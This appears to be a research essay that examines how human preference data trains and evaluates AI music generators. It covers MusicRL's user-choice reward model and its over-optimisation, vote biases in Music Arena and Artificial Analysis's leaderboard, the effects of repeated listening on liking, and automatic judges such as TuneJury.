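For the evaluation, the team compiled 101 prompts from a balanced range of genres, including Gregorian chant, slow trap and a cumbia band on a boat on Colombia's Magdalena river. They selected raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied music and fluent written English. Each rater heard two clips made by different systems for the same prompt and scored each from 1 to 5, based on how well it matched the prompt, its sound quality and its overall appeal. Three raters judged each pair, so each comparison between two systems had 303 judgements.

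The win rates leave out ties. MusicRL-R, for instance, beat MusicLM in 65 per cent of judgements, tied in 22.1 per cent and lost in 12.9 per cent. Wins and losses together make up 77.9 per cent, so its win rate is 65 divided by 77.9, or 83 per cent.

| System | Trained on | Training steps | Win rate against MusicLM | Average rating (1–5) | Wins in 909 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | recordings only | none | – | 3.07 | 133 |
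| MusicRL-R | text match and sound quality | 10,000 | 83% | 3.54 | 362 |
| MusicRL-U | user choices | 2,000 | 74% | 3.54 | 372 |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-R, then user choices | 10,000 + 1,000 | 87% | 3.82 | 460 |

The last two columns cover all of each system's comparisons. Adding up the wins shows that 27 per cent of judgements were ties, so raters often heard no difference large enough to change a score by a point.

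MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R in 66 per cent of the decided judgements and MusicRL-U in 62 per cent. The win over MusicRL-R is the best evidence that the user choices were worth collecting, because the two systems share their first 10,000 training steps and MusicRL-RU adds only a short round of training on user choices. The raters who preferred its music weren't the users who had supplied the choices, so the two groups must share some taste.

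Raters found R and U about equally good, although R did better against MusicLM. If a single Bradley–Terry scale described all three systems, the win rates against MusicLM would imply that R beats U about 63 per cent of the time. With a few hundred judgements per comparison, chance could account for much of this discrepancy. R and U may also have improved on MusicLM in different respects, which a single scale can't represent.

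The evaluation may also have favoured R. The raters' instructions listed three things to consider, and R's training had directly targeted two of them. Users had no such list when they gave out trophies. U might have done better against R if the raters had simply picked the clip they liked better, or if the users themselves had done the evaluation.

The evaluation prompts also differed from what users could request. 9to5Google (2023) reported that when MusicLM opened, it refused certain requests that named artists or included vocals. About a third of the 101 evaluation prompts were for music with singing, rapping or a choir. The user choices therefore probably contain much less vocal music than the evaluation, which would have given the reward model less data for learning to judge vocals.

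### What the users were choosing between

Cideron and colleagues divided the possible reasons for a user's choice into text adherence, sound quality and musicality, and tested the first two on the 15,000 held-out pairs. Users chose the clip with the better text-match score 51.6 per cent of the time, and the clip with the better sound-quality score 53.3 per cent of the time. Retraining the reward model without the prompts didn't noticeably lower its accuracy. The team concluded that neither text adherence nor sound quality was the main reason for people's choices, and that musicality must account for much of the rest.

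However, both clips in a pair came from the same generator and the same prompt. If MusicLM makes two jazz clips for a jazz request, the user can't choose between them by genre. The 51.6 per cent figure therefore reflects how much the clips differed in text adherence as well as how much users cared about it. Pairing a matching clip with one made for a different request would separate these two factors, and users would probably reject the mismatched clip more often than you would expect from these numbers.

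The automatic scores are also imperfect. Suppose that, for two such similar clips, MuLan identifies the better match only 60 per cent of the time, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with users' tastes. If users choose the truly better match with probability s, then MuLan's favourite is also the user's favourite with probability

$$0.6s + 0.4(1-s).$$

Setting this equal to 0.516 gives s = 0.58. Users would then choose the better match 58 per cent of the time, although the measured figure is barely above chance. Nobody knows MuLan's real accuracy on such pairs, so 58 per cent is only an illustration, but an unreliable measure makes what it measures look less important than it is.

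In its third test, the team trained reward models on only 3 to 5 seconds of each clip, and accuracy fell from 60 to 56 per cent. They reasoned that a few seconds are enough to judge sound quality, which stays fairly constant through a clip, whereas musical qualities take longer to show. The fall fits their view that people were responding to more than sound quality. But a distorted passage late in a clip would produce the same fall, because a short excerpt could miss it.

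The full reward model beats guessing by 10 percentage points, and 3 to 5 seconds of audio are enough for 6 of them. Users may have listened for longer and noticed more, but the rest of the clip improved the model's predictions of their choices by only 4 points.

The MusicRL team never measured musicality. They used the word for everything that affected users' choices other than text adherence and sound quality, which includes genre, tempo, familiarity, a preference for whichever clip played first, and accidental clicks. This evidence doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that user preferences "strongly correlate with musicality".

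### Over-optimisation within 2,000 steps

MusicRL-U improved quickly but began to over-optimise on user preferences after fewer than 2,000 training steps, while the text-match and sound-quality scores took around 10,000 steps to optimise. Cideron and colleagues attribute the weaker results of training on all three scores together, compared with leaving the user choices until last, to this difference in speed. In joint training, the generator would have spent thousands of steps exploiting errors in the user reward model by the time it learned to match prompts and produce clean sound.

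In the version the researchers kept, the user-preference score had risen from −1.5 to over 1.5 and estimated sound quality from 3.5 to 4.0, while the text-match score had fallen slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. With further training, the text-match score fell drastically. The earlier test without prompts suggests why. If the reward model's accuracy hardly depends on the prompt, its score mostly reflects whether a clip sounds appealing in general. A generator can then raise its score by making every clip sound more like the music people usually picked, even when a user asks for an eerie church organ.

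The KL penalty, which should limit this kind of drift, was very weak. Cideron and colleagues set its weight to 0.001. Unless they rescaled the scores, this corresponds to a β of about 0.001 in the formula for the trained generator's optimum. For the two equally common styles of love song discussed earlier, a 60 per cent majority would give odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the majority's style at that optimum, a number with 177 digits. The team stopped training before the generator came close to this point.

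Users' choices guided the training, but a few researchers at Google decided when to stop it by checking the automatic scores and listening to the music. Their own taste therefore also influenced MusicRL.

Training on a single narrower score caused a similar problem. When the team trained only on sound quality, the estimated quality rose from 3.5 to 4.6, but after 10,000 steps the clips' scores from the user reward model began to fall. The music apparently became less appealing while the sound was still getting cleaner. Both measurements come from models, and the selected raters never heard this version, so their judgements can't confirm that its music got worse.

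### What 60 per cent agreement can show

Before using the reward model, members of the team judged 156 of the users' pairs. They picked the same clip as the user 60 per cent of the time, about as often as the reward model did. Cideron and colleagues compare this with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement in an OpenAI project on text summaries, and conclude that musical preference is inherently subjective.

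The comparison is weaker than it looks. With only 156 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 52 to 68 per cent. The OpenAI figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and describe workers who had completed paid training, received feedback on their answers and met a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. The calculation also left out pairs where either person had no preference. AI Test Kitchen users had no training and were not selected for agreeing with Google.

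The pairs being compared also differed. Trained workers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time on one set of summaries, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time on the same set. Their agreement with one another fell to about 65 per cent when they compared two summaries from a single system trained with reinforcement learning, the hardest pairs to tell apart. The MusicRL pairs, two clips from one generator for one prompt, are more like these, and 65 per cent is well within the margin of error around 60. When the OpenAI researchers discussed their comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95 per cent, so much of the original disagreement about summaries can't have been deep disagreement about what makes a good one.

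As with the love-song votes, low agreement could come from differing tastes or from inconsistency. Suppose every pair has one clip that most people favour, and each judge picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two judges agree if both pick it or both pick the other one, so 60 per cent agreement means

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.6, \qquad p \approx 0.72.$$

So 72 per cent of people may firmly prefer one clip, or everybody may slightly prefer it and pick it 72 per cent of the time. If they judged the same pairs again, people with firm preferences would always repeat their choices, while people with slight preferences would repeat them only 60 per cent of the time, no more often than they would agree with a stranger.

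Cideron and colleagues report no such repeat, but music researchers have run one for a related task, judging how similar two songs are. In *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation* (2021), raters repeated the listening tests after two weeks. They agreed with their own earlier judgements more than with other people's, and their mood during the test affected how well they agreed with themselves. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) describes this difference as only slight. If choosing a favourite works the same way, raters' inconsistency with themselves could explain much of the disagreement in MusicRL. But people might well be more consistent about what they like than about what sounds similar, so preferences need to be tested separately.

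By the same calculation, a reward model could match listeners' choices more often than listeners match each other's. If p is 0.72 for every pair, two people agree only 60 per cent of the time, but a system that always named the more popular clip would match 72 per cent of individual choices, because its answers wouldn't vary as a listener's do. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* treats agreement between people as an upper limit for automatic systems, on the grounds that it makes no sense for a system to exceed it, but this system would.

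The limit on accuracy is lower if some pairs are much more one-sided than others. Suppose everybody agrees about one pair in five and people split evenly on the rest. Two people still agree 60 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), but even a perfect predictor of the popular choice is right only 60 per cent of the time. MusicRL's reward model could therefore be as accurate as possible or about 12 points short, and the available figures aren't enough to tell which.

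Both calculations assume that the researchers and the users were drawn from the same population. If their tastes differed, agreement between the two groups would understate agreement among users. For example, if the researchers picked the users' favourite 65 per cent of the time, 60 per cent agreement would mean that individual users picked it 83 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement attributed to subjectivity would then come from a difference in taste between Google's staff and its users.

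### Users or hired raters

Cideron and colleagues give three reasons for learning from users rather than from hired raters. The first is that raters may not share users' taste. Companies often recruit raters through crowdsourcing services, which may employ people in countries where the product isn't available, and musical taste varies between cultures.

Their second reason is that someone who types a prompt wants to hear the result, while a hired rater wants to finish the task. A company therefore has to guide raters' judgements with detailed instructions, which can introduce their own bias. The third reason is that users are cheaper. Earlier projects that paid for judgements often collected fewer than 100,000, and a public website can collect far more.

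These are good reasons to prefer users if the aim is to please users like them. But AI Test Kitchen's visitors were an unusual group. They had signed up for an experimental product, and *Google, MusicLM, and music AI's UX problem*, published by Water & Music, describes a tightly managed waitlist. Water & Music's own research team got access and tried the tool "with a music producer's eye". Such users also have different motives from someone putting on music for dinner. They might vote for a clip because it is surprising, or because it matches an awkward prompt, and never want to hear it again.

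More choices from the same visitors don't help with either problem. The project also gave up the repeated judgements of the same pair that smaller studies have. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, between 10 and 20 per cent of each worker's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure how often workers agreed. Where three workers had judged the same pair, taking the majority verdict raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The researchers still usually collected one judgement per pair to cover more pairs.

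Single judgements were a reasonable choice for training MusicRL's reward model too, but a few repeats would have been enough to investigate subjectivity. If Google had shown about 2,400 pairs, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, to the same users a second time, it could have measured how often people make the same choice twice, to within about 2 percentage points.

In future work, Cideron and colleagues would like to reduce noise by keeping only the choices that users made with confidence. In the summarisation project, less confident judgements were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model.

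The team acknowledge that their evaluation partly reopened the population gap they had tried to close. Ordinary users supplied the choices, but selected raters judged the result, and the team propose measuring improvement from the users' perspective in future. The 74 per cent win rate for MusicRL-U, the model trained on those choices, therefore reflects the preferences of experienced English-speaking listeners. The users themselves might have rated its music higher or lower.

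MusicRL reports very little about who those users were. It gives no figures for country, age, language or musical training, or for how many choices the most active users made. Even the number of users is unclear. The paper refers at one point to feedback from "hundreds of thousands of users", which would mean only one or two choices each on average, but that figure may be the number of choices. If a few enthusiasts made most of the choices, the reward model learned mostly from them.

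In the conference version of the paper, Cideron and colleagues warn of majority bias, where one demographic group dominates the feedback and pushes other musical styles aside, and they recommend seeking feedback from a diverse range of people. Readers can't tell whether one group dominated MusicRL's feedback without knowing who took part. The summarisation project had far fewer raters but published a voluntary survey of them. Of the 21 who answered, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino. Google hasn't released the MusicRL choices, as Herremans and Roy point out, so outsiders can't look for signs of a dominant group the way they could with the open collections later used for TuneJury.

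## Music Arena: what a vote between two clips says about listening

Music Arena is a public arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two anonymous systems and vote. The Generative Creativity Lab at Carnegie Mellon University runs it as an academic project and uses the votes to rank music generators. Since summer 2025, the site has collected and published choices like those used to train MusicRL, along with records of how long people listened before they voted.

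### Two tracks and four answers

A user types a request, such as "30 second lo-fi beat". A language model rejects requests that refer to copyrighted music and detects whether the user wants singing. The site then picks two systems at random from those that can handle the request. It delivers both tracks at the same time, so that users can't identify a slow system by the wait, and hides how long each track lasts (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025, *Music Arena*). Users can listen in any order and for as long as they like, but they can't vote until they have played at least four seconds of each track.

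Listeners can give one of four answers: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. After the vote, the site names the two systems and invites comments. Anyone who picked a winner also gets a link to download that track. The download encourages people to choose, but it also gives them a reason to pick a winner when they think the tracks are equally good or equally bad.

Kim and colleagues publish the full log of one vote. A user, probably a member of the team, asked for a Celtic punk song about Music Arena itself. Track A, from the commercial system Riffusion FUZZ, lasted 192 seconds, and track B, from the openly available system ACE-Step, lasted 30. The user played A for 22 seconds, B to the end, and then A for another 26 seconds before voting for A. In the comments, they called it a close call. They thought A had much better music quality but wasn't quite in the requested style, and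 they liked B's lyrics. A reward model trained on the vote alone would learn only that A beat B.

### What the published records show

The log identifies voters only by a scrambled version of their internet address. It has no field for age, country or musical training, so nobody can measure the population gap from it. Kim and colleagues expect American users and AI enthusiasts to be over-represented, and warn that developers may therefore pay more attention to those groups' needs. The scrambled address does let researchers link votes from the same connection and check whether a few people cast most of the votes, which outsiders can't do for MusicRL.

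In slides for a conference panel, Chiang, Saito and colleagues' *Music Arena* (2025) reports that the median listening time for the first track is three times that for the second. Users may need time to get used to the request and the sound quality, and can then judge the second track quickly against the first. Or they may lose patience.

The order of the clips may also affect votes. *APEX* (Husain and Herremans, 2026), a study of the popularity of generated songs, used 1,259 Music Arena votes with a clear winner. Users picked track A 674 times (53.5 per cent) and track B 585 times. If the site assigns systems to the two positions at random, the split should be close to even, and chance would produce a gap this wide only about one time in 80. That calculation assumes the votes are independent, but votes from the same person aren't, so the evidence for a position effect is only suggestive.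 A small bias does little harm to a ranking if each system appears equally often in both positions, but it still adds noise to every preference pair.

It is harder to tell how much of a track influences the vote. MusicRL's reward model lost only about four percentage points of accuracy when given just a few seconds of each clip. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, a benchmark for automatic judges of music, found a bigger loss on Music Arena's longer tracks. For tracks of one to two minutes, their model predicted 81 per cent of votes correctly when given up to the first 120 seconds, but only 64 per cent when given the first ten. For tracks under 30 seconds, the figures were 76 and 72 per cent.

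This could mean that voters listened well past the opening. But the model had been trained on excerpts of up to 120 seconds, so a ten-second excerpt was unfamiliar input. A longer excerpt also gives the model more evidence of a generator's general quality, which a person might already have recognized from the opening. Researchers could use the play and pause times to help separate these explanations by comparing people who heard ten seconds with people who heard the whole track. However, the logs don't record jumps within a track, so 20 seconds of listening could be the opening or several short samples.

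Ma and colleagues also tried to find out what voters were responding to. They fitted a regression to predict the votes from their model's predicted scores for musicality and text adherence, and musicality got about six times the weight (1.23 against 0.20). They conclude that musicality has an overwhelming influence. The weights exaggerate the difference, though. Musicality alone predicted 73 per cent of votes, and text adherence alone predicted 70 per cent. The two scores also have a correlation of 0.85, so the regression can give most of the weight to whichever predictor is slightly better. The Celtic punk vote fits their conclusion, since the user preferred the better-sounding track in the wrong style, but it's only one vote.

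### Artificial Analysis's separate arena

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, runs a separate site with a similar name, the Music Arena, but the two projects now count votes from different kinds of people. Members of the public can still vote on the Artificial Analysis site, but according to the company's *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only blind votes from its "validated private evaluators" affect the ratings. The methodology doesn't explain who the evaluators are or how the company validates them.

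| | Music Arena | Artificial Analysis's arena (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | a university laboratory | a benchmarking company |
| Votes that count | members of the public | private evaluators |
| Requests | typed by the voter | a curated set, plus reviewed suggestions from users |
| Minimum listening | 4 seconds of each track | 10 seconds of each track |
| Track length | varies, hidden from the voter | about 3 minutes where possible |
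| Answers | A, B, tie, both bad | the preferred track |

Artificial Analysis also adjusts the tracks to a similar loudness, so that people don't vote for a track because it is louder. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and converts the scores to an Elo-like scale. Elo ratings come from chess, where a 400-point lead traditionally means odds of ten to one. For a rating difference D, the expected chance of winning is

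$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

On *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for songs with vocals, Suno v6 leads with 1144 points and Melodia v3 is last of 13 with 964. If the company uses the traditional Elo scale, Suno v6 would win about 74 per cent of comparisons with Melodia v3, and Suno v6-mini, at 1132, would beat Suno v6 48 per cent of the time. Each system has about 3,000 samples and the margin of error is 18 points, so Artificial Analysis can't tell which of the top two listeners prefer.

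Artificial Analysis has changed its voters and its listening requirement. In an earlier version, *Music Arena Leaderboard*, it described the votes as "crowdsourced preferences" and asked for five seconds of listening. Developers cite these ratings as independent evidence. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use their generator's rating of 1105 on a preliminary leaderboard as their subjective evaluation. That number means little without the date, the voters and the other systems on the list. Mureka V9.5 has a similar rating, 1102, on the v1.1 leaderboard, but this doesn't show that the two systems are equally good, because Elo ratings are only comparable within one leaderboard.

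### The listener who liked neither clip

Music Arena lets a user reject both tracks by voting "both bad", but researchers often remove these votes before using the data. Ma and colleagues started with 2,800 logs up to December 2025 and removed failed generations, ties and "both bad" votes, which left 1,340 pairs, or 48 per cent. They don't break down the 1,460 removed logs by reason. Husain and Herremans also dropped ties and "both bad" votes to get their 1,259 pairs.

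Ma and colleagues explain that people differ in how much better one track has to be before they call it the winner. This is a reasonable argument for leaving ties out of a test that needs a right answer, but a much weaker one for removing "both bad" votes, because two tracks can be bad in different ways.

Suppose 100 people compare two wedding songs, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. For another pair, 30 choose A, 20 choose B and 50 reject both. The usual filtering removes the votes that reject both songs, so each pair shows a 60 per cent majority for A and gives the same Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.405. The training data for the two pairs then differ only in the number of votes, and don't show that half the listeners disliked both songs in the second pair.

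Ties are easy to keep. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson published an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives them their own probability:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}.$$

The constant ν measures how readily people call a tie. At ν = 1, equally good tracks tie a third of the time, and tracks whose scores differ by 2 tie about a quarter of the time. Because ties are more likely when scores are close, a tie pulls the two tracks' scores closer together.

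A "both bad" vote differs because it records a judgement of the tracks' absolute quality. Davidson's formula, like the original one, depends only on the difference between the scores, so it would give the same result for two excellent tracks as for two bad ones with the same gap. To use this vote, a developer would need a model with a fixed point below which people reject a track, or a method that learns from separate judgements of each output. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a generator on outputs individually marked desirable or undesirable, so a "both bad" vote could supply two undesirable examples.

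Other ways of collecting preferences don't record when a listener rejects every option. To train StepAudio 3 Music with DPO, Feng and colleagues had music experts rank four tracks for each set of instructions and kept only the pair with the widest gap, out of six possible pairs. This gives the generator clear examples to learn from, but if the experts disliked all four tracks, the least bad one still became the example to imitate. For their own collection, Ma and colleagues had 31 expert annotators pick a winner and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratings show which choices were close, but an expert can be very confident that one terrible track is better than another.

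### How liking changes with repetition

A vote records a reaction to the first hearing, or at most the first few minutes, but people often play music they like many times. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people unfamiliar words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces. They saw some items as many as 25 times and others not at all. On average, they gave more favourable ratings to the items they had seen more often, although Zajonc had given them no new reason to like these items.

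The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971) that pleasure rises and then falls as a work becomes more stimulating (an inverted U). Novelty and complexity make a work more stimulating, and repetition makes it less novel. A complicated piece may therefore be too much at first and become more enjoyable over several hearings, while a simple one may be close to its best the first time and then become boring.

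Schellenberg, Peretz and Vieillard tested how repetition affects liking for music in *Liking for happy- and sad-sounding music* (2008). People heard short pieces up to 32 times, either concentrating on the music or attending to something else while it played. Among those who concentrated, liking rose after two hearings and then fell with further repetition, but it kept rising among those who were attending to something else.

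A vote that predicts only immediate liking misses how liking changes with repeated listening. Suppose listeners give a catchy track 7 out of 10 on the first hearing and 5 on the tenth, and a stranger track 6 on the first and 8 on the tenth. The arena vote would favour the catchy track, although most people would be happier owning the other one. Training on such votes would favour music that listeners like most at first.

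No one knows how often generated tracks change places like this. Chmiel and Schubert's *Back to the inverted-U for music preference* (2017) reviewed 57 studies and found that about 88 per cent were compatible with Berlyne's curve. But a study may cover only part of the curve, so a rise in liking, a fall, or a rise followed by a fall can all count as compatible. The curve is therefore better at explaining why liking changed than at predicting which of two new tracks listeners will still like later.

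### Sad music and background music

People also choose music for reasons other than immediate pleasure. In *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness* (2014), Taruffi and Koelsch surveyed 772 people about listening to sad music. Respondents reported feeling nostalgia more often than any other emotion, including sadness, and many turned to sad music when they were distressed or lonely. The same person could reject a bleak cello piece while testing a website and want to hear it after a funeral.

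In the Schellenberg experiment, people who concentrated on the music liked happy-sounding music better than sad-sounding music, but people who heard it in the background liked the two about equally. Arena voters are probably concentrating, because they have to compare the tracks. They may therefore favor happy-sounding music more than they would in everyday listening, although nobody has shown this for generated music.

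For *Uses of Music in Everyday Life* (2004), North, Hargreaves and Hargreaves texted 346 people once a day for two weeks to ask about any music they had heard. Most of it had played while they were doing something else. How much they liked it varied with where they were, who they were with, and whether they had chosen to hear it. An arena keeps these conditions nearly constant, with one person at a screen choosing between two tracks. This makes the comparison fairer, but a vote can't show which track would suit a dinner with friends.

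The user's request gives some indication of what they want the music for. Ma and colleagues argue that people creating music judge it against their original intention, so an automatic judge needs the request as well as the audio. They trained one version of their model with the requests and one without, then tested both on choices made by their expert annotators, who were told to judge musicality independently of the request. Including the requests raised accuracy from 70 to 76 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from requests that included a reference recording. For requests with only a written description, the model got just two more pairs right out of 125. Short descriptions may contain too little information about what the music is for, or the model may be bad at using them.

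### Other people's choices

Music Arena users vote without seeing how anyone else voted, whereas people on streaming services or among friends usually have some idea of what others like. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much knowing this matters in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website called Music Lab.

They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. Participants could listen to the songs, rate them from one to five stars and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them must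 have come from chance and from people influencing one another.

When people could see the download counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so. The winners also differed between worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site sorted the songs by downloads than when it scattered them in a grid. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 in the group that couldn't see the counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that group downloaded most rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the songs it downloaded least rarely did well.

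An arena vote resembles a choice in the group that saw no download counts. This helps when comparing generators, because early luck can't turn a mediocre system into a winner. But people also value sharing music, and a private vote doesn't measure that.

Popularity figures have the opposite problem. Husain and Herremans trained a model on about 211,000 songs from the commercial generators Suno and Udio to predict, from the sound alone, how many streams and likes each song received. They converted both counts to scores based on a song's rank, and suggest that such scores could be used to train generators. On songs the model hadn't seen, its predictions correlated at about 0.35 with the stream scores and 0.41 with the like scores, which means they accounted for roughly 12 and 17 per cent of the variation. A better model might predict more from the audio, but if popularity on these platforms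 works at all as it did in Music Lab, some of the remaining variation comes from early luck and visibility. A generator trained on stream counts would then learn from luck and visibility as well as from the music.

### Listening time, skips and faces

Developers could observe what listeners do instead of asking for a vote, but in Music Arena's example the result depends on what they measure. The user heard at most a quarter of track A and all of track B, so the completion rate favours B. They spent 49 seconds on A and 31 on B, so total listening time favours A, which also won the vote. However, B lasted only 30 seconds, so it could hardly have won on listening time. The user may have returned to A because they enjoyed it, but they described the choice as close, so they may just have needed to hear it again to decide.

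Skips are easier to collect, since streaming services record them automatically. In *The Skip* (2014), Paul Lamere, who worked at Spotify, analysed billions of plays and found that listeners skipped 24 per cent of songs within five seconds, 35 per cent within 30 seconds and nearly half before the end. But people skipped more on phones than on desktop computers, which suggests that skipping depends partly on whether the button is within reach. Someone may also skip a favourite song because it doesn't suit the moment, or let a dull one play because they are washing up. Replays have a similar weakness, since a parent may play a lullaby many times for a child without wanting to hear it.

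Viewers can also give feedback through their facial expressions, without pressing anything. In *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Jaques and colleagues used this feedback to improve Sketch-RNN, a Google system that draws simple pictures stroke by stroke. They recorded the faces of a small group of people looking at its sketches and used software to estimate their emotions. A second neural network learned to steer Sketch-RNN towards drawings that it predicted would get more positive expressions. In later tests, people rated the new sketches higher than the originals and showed more positive expressions when looking at them.

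The ratings matter because they didn't come from the signal the researchers had optimised. Without them, it would be possible that the system had only learned to make people laugh at bad drawings. Smiles are also a better measure for a quick sketch of a cat than for music. A listener absorbed in a slow piece may show nothing, and one who loves it may cry, which would count as a failure in a system trained to increase smiles.

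Other bodily measurements have the same difficulty. In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (2025), Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez measured pupils, blinking and skin response in 88 people watching videos with either human-composed or AI-generated music. People's pupils widened more with the generated music, and they described it as more arousing, but they found the human-composed music more familiar. Wider pupils can come from excitement or mental effort, so the result doesn't show which music people would rather hear again.

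### Why votes are still useful

Votes have large practical advantages over these alternatives. Kim and colleagues note that a conventional listening study often costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, and that studies use different questions and participants, so readers can't compare their results. An arena gives people free access to music generators in return for votes, and the same crowd judges every system. Chiang and colleagues also argue that controlled listening tests are a poor substitute for real musical enjoyment. Arena users at least type their own requests, whereas laboratory participants usually judge clips somebody else chose.

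Lamere's figures show that people reject a lot of music in ordinary life almost as quickly as a listener who judges a piece in four seconds. People who abandon a track in its opening seconds will rarely hear it ten times, even if the tenth hearing would have been rewarding.

Music Lab also gives some reason to trust independent first reactions, at least when the differences are large. Salganik and Watts strengthened the case in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), where they inverted the popularity chart partway through an experiment with 12,207 people. Most songs kept some of their false popularity or unpopularity, but the very best eventually recovered. An arena's votes are therefore probably a good guide to which generators are much better than others. They are less reliable for ranking close rivals such as Suno v6 and v6-mini, where a small change in liking after a few more hearings could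 reverse the order.

Music Arena could measure how often this happens. It can already recognise returning connections, so it could offer people a pair they voted on a month earlier, let them play both tracks several times, and ask them to choose again.

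## Automatic music judges and the people whose ratings they learned

Several research groups published reward models for music in 2025 and 2026. Anyone can use them as automatic judges to rank finished generators or train new ones, so a few raters can influence generators they have never heard of.

Preference learning for audio is a young field. For *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2026), Broukhim, Shen and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025 and found that only 30 of about 500 papers applied preference learning to audio, including speech.

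### Who rated the music

For *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) sought expert opinion on 2,399 songs, most of them from five song generators. The 16 raters all had musical backgrounds, and they had to hear a whole song before scoring it from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, natural vocal phrasing, clear structure and overall musicality. Four people rated each song, an average of about 600 songs, or 35 hours of music, per rater. The team describe the result as an approximation to the consensus of expert musicians, not a measure of personal taste.

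Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, with a collection called AIME. More than 2,500 paid workers on the website Prolific each answered six questions about pairs of ten-second instrumental clips. The researchers accepted only fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used music streaming services. From longer tracks, they used the ten seconds with the most energy.

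Three other relevant collections are MusicPrefs, which contains crowdworkers' comparisons; CMI-Pref, which Ma and colleagues collected for their benchmark; and Audiobox Aesthetics, from Meta.

| Collection | Size | What raters judged | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval | 2,399 songs | five qualities, each from 1 to 5 | 16 people with musical backgrounds; no age or country given |
| AIME | 15,600 comparisons | which clip they preferred (half the questions) or which fitted a description better (the other half) | over 2,500 crowdworkers aged 18–34; no country or musical training given |
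| MusicPrefs | about 2,500 comparisons | sound fidelity and musicality | crowdworkers, who didn't see the requests |
| CMI-Pref | 4,027 comparisons | which clip was more musical, and which followed the request better | 31 annotators, described as experts; the team kept little personal data |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | 29 hours of audio | production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness | people rating speech and other sounds as well as music |

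"Musicality" means different things in these collections. In SongEval it means overall enjoyment. Under the CMI-Pref guidelines, annotators were to pick the clip that sounded more like a finished, natural and professional piece of work. A glossary listed steady, driving rhythms among the good qualities, and chaotic rhythms, random loops and distortion among the faults. Guidelines like these help annotators judge consistently, but they also build in the taste of whoever wrote them, so an annotator who loves noise music would have to vote against it.

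The annotators also worked quickly. They had to consider how a piece developed, but they listened for a median of 13.5 seconds per clip, and half the clips lasted 30 seconds or more.

### TuneJury's 67 and 91 per cent

Kim and colleagues trained TuneJury, the judge they released, on 17,554 pairs. Of these, 12,480 (71 per cent) came from AIME and 2,491 came from SongEval's ratings, so AIME's young English-speaking streaming users had far more influence on the judge than SongEval's musicians did.

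Kim and colleagues used all 15,600 AIME comparisons to train and test TuneJury, including the half in which workers chose the clip that better fitted a description. Roughly 6,200 of its training answers are therefore about fit to a description, although its single score is supposed to predict preference. The practical effect may be small, because the generator Suno v3.5 came first on both questions. Suno may be better at both, or workers may have assumed that the better-sounding clip was also the better match.

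TuneJury makes little use of the written request. When the researchers removed the requests from 2,035 test pairs, it picked a different clip in only 169. Of those 169 pairs, it was right on 89 with the request and 80 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Overall, TuneJury picked the winner in 70.9 per cent of the test pairs. It was right on 67 per cent of AIME's pairs and 91 per cent of SongEval's. This gap isn't good evidence that SongEval's musicians agree with one another more than AIME's crowdworkers do, because the SongEval pairs left out close calls. SongEval's raters scored songs one at a time, and Kim and colleagues paired only songs whose average scores differed by at least 0.5. Two songs that scored 3.4 and 3.6, for example, could not be paired. AIME kept its close calls, each decided by one person's vote.

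Another of their tests supports this explanation. They trained a version of TuneJury without the musicians' ratings in SongEval, and it still got 81.5 per cent of the SongEval pairs right, much better than the full version did on AIME's pairs. The SongEval pairs must therefore be easier. To find out whether musicians agree more, researchers would need both groups to judge the same pairs.

Some indirect evidence suggests that musicians and the public like similar music. The judge trained only on SongEval's ratings correctly predicted 73.9 per cent of 1,340 votes from Music Arena, the public voting site. The judge from Ma and colleagues predicted 73.4 per cent and TuneJury 71.9 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of more than two percentage points, so no judge is clearly better than the others. Ratings from SongEval's sixteen musicians were about as useful for predicting the public's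 votes as much larger collections of comparisons.

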